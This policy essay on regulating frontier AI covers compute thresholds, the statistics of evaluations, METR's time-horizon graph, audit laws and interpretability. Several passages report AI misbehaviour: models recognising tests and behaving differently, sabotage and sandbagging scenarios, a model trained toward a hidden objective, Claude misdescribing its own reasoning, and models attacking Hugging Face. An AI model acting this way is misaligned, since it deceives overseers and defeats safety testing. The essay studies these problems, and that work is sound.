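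The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the more than 30 models above the threshold are very unlikely to all meet that definition. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. On that trend, a threshold that kept pace with the largest runs would have risen from 10^25 in mid-2024 to about 1.6 × 10^26 in mid-2026.

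Meanwhile, developers have found more ways to improve a model after its main training run. In reinforcement learning, a model uses compute to attempt many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main run, because the scaling laws described that run and later training usually added only about 1 per cent to the compute. The AI Act's recitals also count later training and the generation of synthetic data. If a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the main run and 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the total exceeds the Act's threshold, but the main run alone does not. The legislators' broader count suits current training methods better than the researchers' advice does, although it had less evidence behind it at the time.

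Inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers, is harder to fit into a threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the threshold may match one above it if given enough time on each question. But an older model such as GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. A law that counted inference would lose the simplicity of the original measure, because it would have to look at how each customer used the model, which a developer can't know before training.

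Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, lets a developer get similar abilities with less compute. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines address this by requiring a developer that distils a model to take into account the compute used for the original. That works well when one company makes both models, but a company that distils a competitor's model may not know how much compute the competitor used. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, takes even less compute, typically under 1 per cent of the main training run according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

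A compute threshold meant to select the most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow. If it is meant to select models above a fixed level of danger, it has to fall as better methods get more out of the same compute, so one number can't serve both purposes for long. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities implies that the threshold should track the most advanced models, but the dangers the Commission mentions, such as help with biological weapons, do not go away when a stronger model is released.

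The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect a misunderstanding. Better algorithms change what a given amount of compute can produce, but more efficient hardware only makes that compute cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The drafters may have wanted to account for how many companies the threshold affects, which would be sensible, but the text doesn't show whether they did.

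A Commission spokesman told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models were probably already above the threshold, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. He concluded that the Commission should adjust the threshold and add measures of capability. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who also supported a revision.

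In February 2026, an internal note listed reviewing the threshold as a Commission priority but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a new number, four months before it gained the power to enforce the rules.

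### A crude line or an accurate one

Almost everyone who defends compute thresholds admits that compute measures the wrong thing. They argue that a company has to know whether a law applies to it. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation, though it also urges care in choosing what to measure. Casper and colleagues add that compute and cost may be the only workable options until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

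This defence is strong when the duty is as light as registration, but it weakens as duties grow, and it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the European think tank CERRE, also objects that a FLOP threshold isn't neutral between technologies, because it misses a company that gets the same abilities by another method.

Capability tests are the obvious alternative, but a developer can choose favorable ones or train a model to do badly on them. The tests also come too late to protect a model from theft during training. Another possible compromise is effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation for now, because researchers don't agree on how to calculate it and a regulator would need to know the developer's methods.

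The American executive order of June 2026 nevertheless based its threshold on capability. It told security agencies and other officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to decide when a model should count as a "covered frontier model", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Developers can then choose to give agencies access for 30 days before a wider release (DLA Piper, 2026). These tests cover only one danger, but they measure it much more directly than a FLOP count does. However, developers can't calculate the result in advance, and outside researchers can't check whether the threshold is sensible.

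## Evaluations: from experiment to legally required audit

A capability test is harder to interpret than a FLOP count, and the terminology changes between research and law. Researchers mostly run evaluations, while the new state laws mostly refer to audits, which are a different activity.

### What a test can show

When a model breaks into a test computer, the testers learn that it can do so, provided that it hadn't memorised the solution or exploited a mistake in the scoring. A failure is weaker evidence that the model can't, because the result also depends on how the testers try to draw out its abilities, including how many attempts they allow. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will record a failure 95 per cent of the time. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 40 per cent, and with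 100, which an attacker may be able to automate, it is over 99 per cent.

In tests of a model's behaviour, the testers usually hope that nothing happens. Say they give a model 100 independent chances to sabotage a task and it never does. If the true rate of sabotage is p, the chance of 100 clean trials is (1 − p)^100. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a model sabotages none of 100 test tasks, a true sabotage rate of about 3 per cent is still compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence. In general, zero failures in n trials leaves an upper limit of about 3/n, so lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. A model that handled a million similar tasks a day could sabotage up to 30,000 of them at the first limit and up to 100 at the second.

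This calculation also treats every run as independent, which can make the limit too low. If the testers ran ten scenarios ten times each, and the model always reacts to a given scenario in the same way, they have only ten independent results, and the limit rises to about 26 per cent. Even that limit applies only to tasks like those in the test, so a model that never sabotaged a spreadsheet during testing might still sabotage the model meant to replace it.

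Models that recognise tests make all of this worse, because they can behave differently in a test than in real use. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report published with a new model) described outside testing by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Apollo found nothing egregious, but it declined to give a formal assessment because the model's output so often noted that it was probably being tested. Anthropic told readers not to treat the testing as evidence in either direction. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested.

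Counting such remarks is a crude measure, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo's result is easy to distort. A briefing could truthfully say that "outside testers found no egregious misbehaviour", and readers could conclude that the model had passed when Apollo had declined to give a verdict.

### Narrow tests and broad claims

People describe models' successes on tests too broadly. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief for policymakers, recommends asking exactly what someone is claiming, what was tested, and whether the two match. It distinguishes criteria, such as accuracy in arithmetic, which testers can measure directly, from constructs, such as intelligence, which they can't. A high arithmetic score supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but it is poor evidence that the model is intelligent.

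Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65 per cent of the time. They consider three claims that a good score might support. The first is that the model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and GPQA mostly supports this. The second is that the model can answer questions in specialised science generally. Supporting that claim would require tests in other subjects, such as medicine and engineering, and questions without ready-made options. The third is that the model has general graduate-level reasoning. GPQA provides very little evidence for this, because it includes no reasoning outside science and nobody has shown that its scores correlate with other measures of reasoning.

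They reach these verdicts by checking five kinds of validity:

- whether the test covers all the relevant cases (content)
- whether it agrees with an established measure (criterion)
- whether it measures the intended concept (construct)
- whether it carries over to other settings (external)
- what happens when people act on the scores (consequential)

Salaudeen and colleagues call their own scoring subjective, and another expert might well grade GPQA differently. The brief also does not show that models reason badly. Even if a model reasoned very well, its GPQA score would be weak evidence of that.

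The brief also slightly overstates the law, which suggests that researchers, like legislators, can drop conditions when they summarise. It says that Article 51 of the EU AI Act "already uses benchmark performance to classify AI risk levels". Article 51 decides only whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. It mentions benchmarks as one way to assess this, but its presumption of systemic risk is based on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

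### METR's time-horizon graph

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, publishes a graph that has suffered from this more than most. It comes from Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. For each model they then fitted a curve, which in simplified form is

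chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. The graph plots h against each model's release date. In the original paper, h doubled roughly every seven months from 2019.

In late 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. Grace Huckins reported in MIT Technology Review's *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (2026) that many people read the vertical axis as the time a model can work on its own. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, had already corrected this reading in January 2026 in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*. He explained that the hours measure the human labour a model can replace at a 50 per cent success rate, and that models usually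 finish much faster than people do. A model with a five-hour horizon might need 20 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours, or it might run for ten hours and fail.

Kwa also pointed out that the estimates are less precise than they look. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and he wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Time horizons vary even more with the kind of work. When METR applied the method to other fields, horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

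The headline task length in the original paper is the length that models completed half the time, a success rate few employers would accept from a worker. The length they completed 80 per cent of the time was only about a fifth as long. Task length also depends on who is timed. On a sample of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so "a five-hour task" means five hours for a capable newcomer. Someone who knows the project might finish it in under an hour.

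These caveats don't invalidate the trend. Later models have gone well past Opus 4.5, and METR's staff told Huckins that they still found the graph informative. Kwa also told her that he expected the caveats to be lost in the hype whatever METR did. He is probably right, because everyone already understands "hours", so readers don't notice that they need a definition. A bill based on this graph that covered models "capable of eight hours of autonomous operation" would regulate something the graph doesn't measure.

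### From evaluation to audit

GPQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and keep changing their approach to try to break a model's safeguards. They can prove that a safeguard is breakable by breaking it, but they prove little if they give up. Benchmarks and red-teaming are both ways of evaluating a model. An audit compares an organisation's conduct with a standard, which can be done without testing a model. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as that a developer ran the tests it reported.

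Outside research, people use "evaluation" and "audit" almost interchangeably. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), an October report by Khari Johnson of CalMatters, describes AI evaluators as professionals "who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them". It also calls California's new register of auditors a registry of evaluators. This does little harm in a newspaper, but in a statute the choice of word can determine whether the job goes to an accountant or to someone who knows how to get a model to attack a network.

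Illinois used the term "audit" in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to check that they comply with the act. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the audit must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

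American accountants who audit a private company's accounts follow generally accepted auditing standards, a published body of rules on independence, evidence and record-keeping. Nobody has written an equivalent for frontier AI. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told legislators that the AI auditing "ecosystem" was "virtually non-existent". In their letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in its analysis of SB 813, they complained that there were no comprehensive standards for audit procedures, no robust rules for auditors' conduct and too few resources for complex audits.

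The four groups had a reason to stress the gap because they were opposing AB 1405, a bill to register and regulate AI auditors. The bill would have filled part of that gap, but the groups were still largely right about the standards. The Illinois act presupposes that some standards exist, and whether that is a mistake depends on what the auditor has to do. An auditor checking that a company followed its own framework can use many of the methods of accountancy, such as reading the company's promises, sampling its records, interviewing staff, and confirming that each test took place before release. But accountancy has no method for judging whether the tests were any good.

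Suppose one developer promises five demanding tests of whether its model can help with biological weapons but runs only four, while another promises one easy test and runs it. The first has to explain a material deviation, while the second has complied even though its model may be far more dangerous. Auditing companies against their own rules therefore rewards modest promises, unless someone else sets a minimum. These audits do catch companies that break their promises, which the public would otherwise have to rely on the companies to admit.

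The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" may only seem to have a shared meaning, with legislators taking it to mean an agreed way of checking AI and auditors taking it to mean an agreed way of checking paperwork. There is no public evidence of what the Illinois legislators believed. But a Massachusetts amendment repeats the phrase word for word, as one would expect of a term that nobody has yet had to apply.

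### California's two laws

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required a yearly compliance audit, but legislators dropped the clause. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The table compares them with the Illinois act and the Massachusetts amendment.

| Text | Who has the main duty | What the duty is | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
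| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Hire an auditor to check compliance with the act | Every year |
| California SB 813, signed September 2026 | The state's Government Operations Agency | Select and regulate "independent verification organizations" | By 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405, signed September 2026 | The agency and AI auditors | Open a public register; auditors must join it and follow rules on independence | By 1 January 2029 |
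| Massachusetts amendment 471, offered July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Hire an auditor for compliance and an evaluator for the models' dangers | Every year for the audit, at least every 120 days for the evaluation |

Under an early version of SB 813, private bodies would have certified models. If a certified model injured someone and the developer was sued, the court would have started by presuming that the developer had taken reasonable care. By June 2026 the bill had dropped this presumption and instead set up a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards. The signed law has no commission. According to its official summary, the agency will designate the verification organisations, convene working groups to identify standards, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. Each designated organisation must also report every year.

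The meaning of "independent verification organization" changed as the bill was revised. In the June draft, the term meant an auditor able to judge whether a system substantially exceeded the minimum legal requirements. In the signed law, it means a body with demonstrated expertise in assessing a system's risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. A draft federal bill from the same month uses the term for licensed firms that check whether developers comply with the bill and whether their frameworks are adequate. A company that hires an "independent verification organization" could therefore be buying any of three services. The Californian drafters kept revising the definition, which suggests that they knew it mattered.

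AB 1405 is more like trade licensing. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the law's official summary. Auditors must put their registration number on advertisements, and give the company they audit a report with a signed statement that they followed the law. They may not take on an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, or look for a job with the company during the audit. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

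Earlier versions of the law would have opened the register in 2027. They also barred auditors from working for a company for a year after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous year. The general ban on interests that impair independence may cover some of those cases, but a fixed period is much easier to enforce. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the law's reporting and independence requirements. This is reasonable if the audit checks compliance, since accountants already answer to their own board, but harder to justify if it looks for dangerous capabilities.

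Neither official summary mentions any requirement that developers have their models audited, but the CBS News headline is *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". StateScoop describes the two laws as a system for evaluating models "for compliance with state law", which fits the June draft of SB 813 better than the signed version. A legislator in another state who read only the CBS headline could easily believe that California had already tried mandatory audits.

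### Two jobs in one amendment

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment that Senator Rush offered in July to an economic development bill, separates auditing from evaluation. An auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied with the chapter's rules. An evaluator assesses the developer's models for each type of catastrophic risk. The evaluator must have access to the most capable models, may question the company, and must consider whether the models could automate AI research.

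The evaluator also reviews the developer's latest risk report, including how rigorous it is, whether its redactions are appropriate and whether the evaluator disagrees with any of its claims. A public version of the review must appear within 30 days. These requirements do much to preserve the conditions attached to a finding, because the review must describe its method and the information behind it, and the evaluator is legally required to publish any disagreement.

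These provisions closely follow the framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. In the passages quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the two texts cover the same points in the same order: rigour, the "appropriateness and materiality" of redactions, and disagreement. They also share a plan for standards, licensing and pooled funding. The framework therefore probably supplied much of the proposed law within about a month. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic parted from other technology companies over the proposal. The clause is stricter than the Illinois act that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, and its origin doesn't make it bad, but legislators should know where it came from.

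Under the amendment, evaluations could begin on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to publish standards for evaluators. The first evaluators might therefore finish several rounds before those standards were published.

### Being let back in

The Massachusetts text requires that an evaluator have no financial dependence on the developer, but lets the developer pay the evaluator at market rates if no other funding exists. The payment can't depend on the findings, but the developer can still consider them when deciding whether to hire the evaluator again. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CalMatters that evaluators tell her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost. She wonders what they avoid saying as a result.

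Johnson's report shows legislators learning about these difficulties while they write the rules. The difficulties include conflicts of interest and the lack of a single task against which to check a general-purpose system. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether evaluators should work inside the leading companies and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit. By then he had already signed both laws. Roughly three in four Californians surveyed by the Carnegie Endowment in the spring said the government should require tests of advanced models.

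Evaluators have proposed rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks frontier companies to bring in several evaluation organisations with full editorial control. No such organisation should belong to a frontier company, do other significant business with one, or take payment that depends on its findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds many gaps in the Forum's longer standard. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs and pending offers, and that it can't stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. His language is harsh (he calls the evaluations "clearly captured"), and his main illustration is an invented family of rag dolls, which shows what the rules would permit but not how often it happens. Still, evaluators told Bauer-Kahan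 about the same pressure.

Funding is a problem even when nobody tries to influence anyone. When METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked the software platform Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the access for free, and the model came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Paying for the access itself might not have changed METR's conclusions. But few non-profits could have paid that much, and if a law requires independent evaluation without funding it, the companies will mostly set the terms.

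### Requiring audits before the science is settled

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it wasn't obvious which standards would be appropriate for testing AI systems, and that the way to find out was to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". By June 2026 it wanted mandatory tests, though many of the scientific questions were still open. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) calls current practice "strikingly thin" and argues for ongoing evaluation with a basis in law, rather than occasional technical checks. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the science, just as Anthropic and OpenAI were giving outside evaluators more work.

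One argument for requiring audits anyway is that the trade associations' complaint is circular. As long as companies can refuse audits, few people will train as AI auditors and no profession will agree on standards. In accountancy, the legal requirement came before the standards. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sold shares to the public to have independent accountants certify their figures, and the profession didn't approve its first generally accepted auditing standards until 1948. Compliance audits also require much less science than tests for danger, and they produce the kind of evidence that Casper and colleagues want from process regulation.

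In 1938, the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented about $19 million of inventory and customers' debts. Its auditors had missed the fraud partly because auditors were not then expected to inspect warehouses. The scandal led to better procedures, but by then investors had trusted certified accounts for years. A company that passed an early AI audit would certainly publicize the result, which could give the same false comfort.

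The harm a weak audit does depends largely on what the law lets a company do with the result. The early version of SB 813 would have let a company use a certificate as a defence in court before anyone knew whether the certifiers could tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Without that defence, a bad audit mostly wastes money and misleads the people who read it. Illinois only requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the findings, so most readers may learn that a company "substantially complied" without learning what it had promised to do.

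## Interpretability: one word with several meanings

An auditor who can't tell whether a company's tests were any good might prefer to examine the model's internal computations. The study of these computations is called mechanistic interpretability. Many policy texts call for AI that is interpretable, explainable or transparent, but only a few use these words for mechanistic interpretability. Most use them for something else, such as a letter to a rejected applicant or a user manual.

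### Four different requests

Suppose a bank turns down a loan because an AI system gave the applicant a low score. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly serious effects on them, and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. If the system is a scorecard that starts at 600 points, subtracts 40 for each missed payment and requires 550, the bank can explain that two missed payments brought the applicant down to 520.

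The bank itself needs instructions, and Article 13 requires the maker of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The article mostly lists information that belongs in a manual: the intended purpose, the measured accuracy, known circumstances that create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. It also mentions technical features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable", which seems to allow systems that have none.

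Disclosure laws serve the public and regulators. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises two Californian examples in its analysis of SB 813. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, though they may redact trade secrets. The AI Transparency Act makes the producers of generative AI put a hidden label in the images, video and audio their systems create. A company could obey both laws without knowing why its model behaves as it does.

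Mechanistic interpretability appears in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. According to the plan, technologists understand how language models work at a high level but often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes the models hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan recommends a research programme led by DARPA, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation. Its description of the science is fair, and funding research is sensible because interpretability methods don't yet work well enough for policymakers to require them.

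| What someone asks for | Text | Who receives it | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason | EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Instructions | EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | A manual with accuracy, limits and oversight |
| Disclosure | California's SB 53 and AI Transparency Act | The public and regulators | A published framework, or a label in generated content |
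| Mechanistic interpretability | US AI Action Plan | Researchers and developers | An account of the internal computation that predicts behaviour |

In the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in January 2023, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the output means to the user. Mechanistic interpretability is therefore closer to NIST's "explainability", while NIST's "interpretability" is close to what Article 13 requires.

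The framework adds that organisations can often deal with poor interpretability by describing why a system made a particular recommendation. That is good advice for a loan score, but a staffer who read it alongside the Action Plan could conclude that a written notice would solve a problem the government wants to fund research on. NIST also houses the center that the plan names as a partner, so the reader couldn't tell from the agency's name that the meaning had changed.

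### Finding a feature and changing it

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides interpretability research into three threads. Some researchers build models that are simple enough to understand from the start, like the scorecard. Others try to explain why a model made a particular decision, for example by estimating how much each input contributed. Mechanistic researchers ask how a trained network solves a whole class of problems. They break the network into parts, guess what each part does and check the guess.

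A language model turns each fragment of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change as the text passes through the model's layers. Reading the numbers one at a time tells researchers little, because a single unit responds to unrelated things. In Perrigo (2024), in *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, Anthropic gives the example of a unit that might respond to semicolons in code, to burritos and to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many units. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that learns to rewrite a list of activations x as a sum:

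x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, which researchers call a feature, and each f is a number, zero or greater, for how strongly that feature is present. The constant b is the same for every text. If x̂ is the value of the whole sum, training in its simplest form makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The resulting dictionary may contain millions of features, of which only a few are active on any fragment of text. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature.

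To test the label, they change the feature's strength from f to another value c by replacing x with x + (c − f)d, then let the model continue running. MacDiarmid, Tamkin and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature they found seemed to represent unsafe code. According to Perrigo, Claude wrote code with a security hole when they stimulated this feature and harmless code when they suppressed it.

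Many language models used to claim that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The research lab Transluce examined the units that were most active when one of Meta's small Llama models made this mistake, and found that some usually responded to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. In a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the units for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superhuman AI, describe the experiment in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site. Yudkowsky applauded the demo but pointed out that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

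Transluce's result is good evidence that those units contributed to that error in that model. It doesn't explain how the model does arithmetic, and the units for dates may be useful in other contexts.

### What the method can support

The dictionary leaves a lot out. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built one with 16 million features for GPT-4 in 2024. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's approximation of them, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured what the model was computing. They told Perrigo that finding every feature with their current technique would take more computing power than training the model had.

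An incomplete dictionary makes it very hard to show that something is absent. If researchers suppress a feature for fraud and the model stops writing fraudulent emails, they have found one cause of the behaviour. The model may have other ways to produce such emails, perhaps through features missing from the dictionary. Failing to find any feature for fraud would be even weaker evidence that the model cannot write them.

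Labels can also be wrong, because the examples that activate a feature most strongly may all concern one topic while its weaker activations, which are far more common, correspond to something else. Sharkey and colleagues add that sparsity is only a proxy for meaning. Training rewards a dictionary for using few features, and researchers hope people can understand those features. The method also describes activations at one point in the network and explains much less of the computation between points.

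Stephen Casper, a co-author of that paper, complained in *EIS XIII* (2024) that Anthropic had shown off its most attractive examples without comparing them with other techniques. Developers already have many ways to change a model's behaviour, including further training. Casper suggested a fairer test, in which researchers settle on a list of changes beforehand, try to make them by adjusting features, and see whether this works better than the alternatives.

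Google DeepMind later did something similar for a different task, spotting harmful requests. In March 2025 its researchers reported that features from sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, which is a single weighted sum of activations, trained on labelled examples. They also gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. SignalFire's *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?* mentions a New York Times article in which a Google DeepMind lead admitted becoming disillusioned with a popular technique after a year of focused work.

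Other results are more encouraging. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is some evidence that examining a model's internals helps, though the training data also helped a great deal, and the organisers knew there was something to find. Later that year, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios, which ordinary testing would not have revealed.

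Researchers have also found models giving false accounts of their own reasoning. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude sometimes described doing a calculation for easy questions it could answer almost instantly, but the company's tools found no trace of one. The tools could have missed it, but the finding is still a good reason for a bank not to meet its duty under Article 86 by asking a chatbot why it rejected someone. The answer would be clear, and the applicant might well find it meaningful, but it might have nothing to do with the decision.

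Sharkey and colleagues hope mechanistic interpretability will eventually help people monitor and control models and predict their behavior, but they think researchers must first solve many open problems in its methods and applications. The 2026 International AI Safety Report likewise lists poor understanding of models' inner workings among the technical obstacles to managing risk. Amodei, whose company Anthropic does much of this research, is optimistic. He wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

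A regulator can reasonably treat an interpretability finding as a reason to investigate further. But developers couldn't comply with a law requiring them to certify, from a model's internals, that the model has no hidden goals, because no existing tool can establish this.

### The claim that the problem was solved

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, submitted written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's 2023 inquiry into large language models. It acknowledged that supporters of AI safety guidelines often bring up the "black box" nature of models, but asserted that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. The same passage appeared in a letter to President Biden. According to the Press Herald, the signatories included the heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify. *If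 Anyone Builds It* also lists the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta.

Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, told the US Senate much the same that December. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023), he argued that open-source software is safe because thousands of people examine every line and find the flaws. An obvious objection is that a model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers, which anyone can download from an open model but nobody can read. Casado answered in one sentence that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem", without naming an advance or citing a paper.

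Both documents seem to come from the same template. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to British peers, changes "U.S." to "U.K." in several places but still says that "America's AI leadership is crucial".

The most likely candidate for the advance is a paper that Anthropic published in October 2023. According to MacDiarmid and colleagues, the paper's method had recovered meaningful features from a small, single-layer model, and a major worry at the time was that it might not work on large models. Commercial language models have dozens of layers. The British submission may be older than the paper. UK Parliament's *Large language models* gives 5 September 2023 as the deadline for evidence, but *If Anyone Builds It* dates the submission after the letter to Biden, which followed the executive order of 30 October.

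The word "solved" would have been an exaggeration even with the condition "in a one-layer model", because Anthropic had not claimed to explain even that small model fully. The distortion therefore went beyond the usual loss of a condition.

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied that almost anyone in machine learning should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Gao wrote in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Casado admitted when pressed that the claim was untrue. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and said that he hadn't proofread the letter and didn't care much about the issue. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody has corrected the record with either government.

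Casper partly blamed Anthropic. He thought its publicity about interpretability had helped create the impression that the problem was solved, and that researchers should write with hostile readers in mind. Commenters on his post replied that Anthropic had always described the problem as unsolved and that the error was Andreessen Horowitz's. Casper accepted much of this but still wanted to know where the misconception had come from. The commenters have the better case about responsibility, since careful wording can't stop someone from writing "solved" without a citation. But paper titles do matter to people who read nothing else.

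One commenter also called the claim a lie, but Casado's admission does not show what he believed in December 2023, and Carmack's explanation points to carelessness. The strongest criticism of the firm is that it apparently did not correct its statement to two governments after one of its own partners had conceded that it was wrong. The episode should also make officials wary of trusting a letter because eminent people signed it, since LeCun signed this one and has as much contributory expertise in neural networks as anyone alive.

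The claim doesn't seem to have persuaded the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which wrote in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that people typically describe a model's process as a "black box" because they can't always trace how an input leads to an output. It listed interpretability as a major research area where some improvement within three years was highly likely. The committee did cite Andreessen Horowitz several times, but on competition and regulatory capture.

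Members had heard from 41 expert witnesses, and Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, was their specialist adviser. Some of the evidence they cited for the shortcomings of language models, including the difficulty of interpreting black-box processes, came from Microsoft and Google, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate those shortcomings. A legislator with only the letter would have had nothing to compare it with.

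### Secret or unreadable

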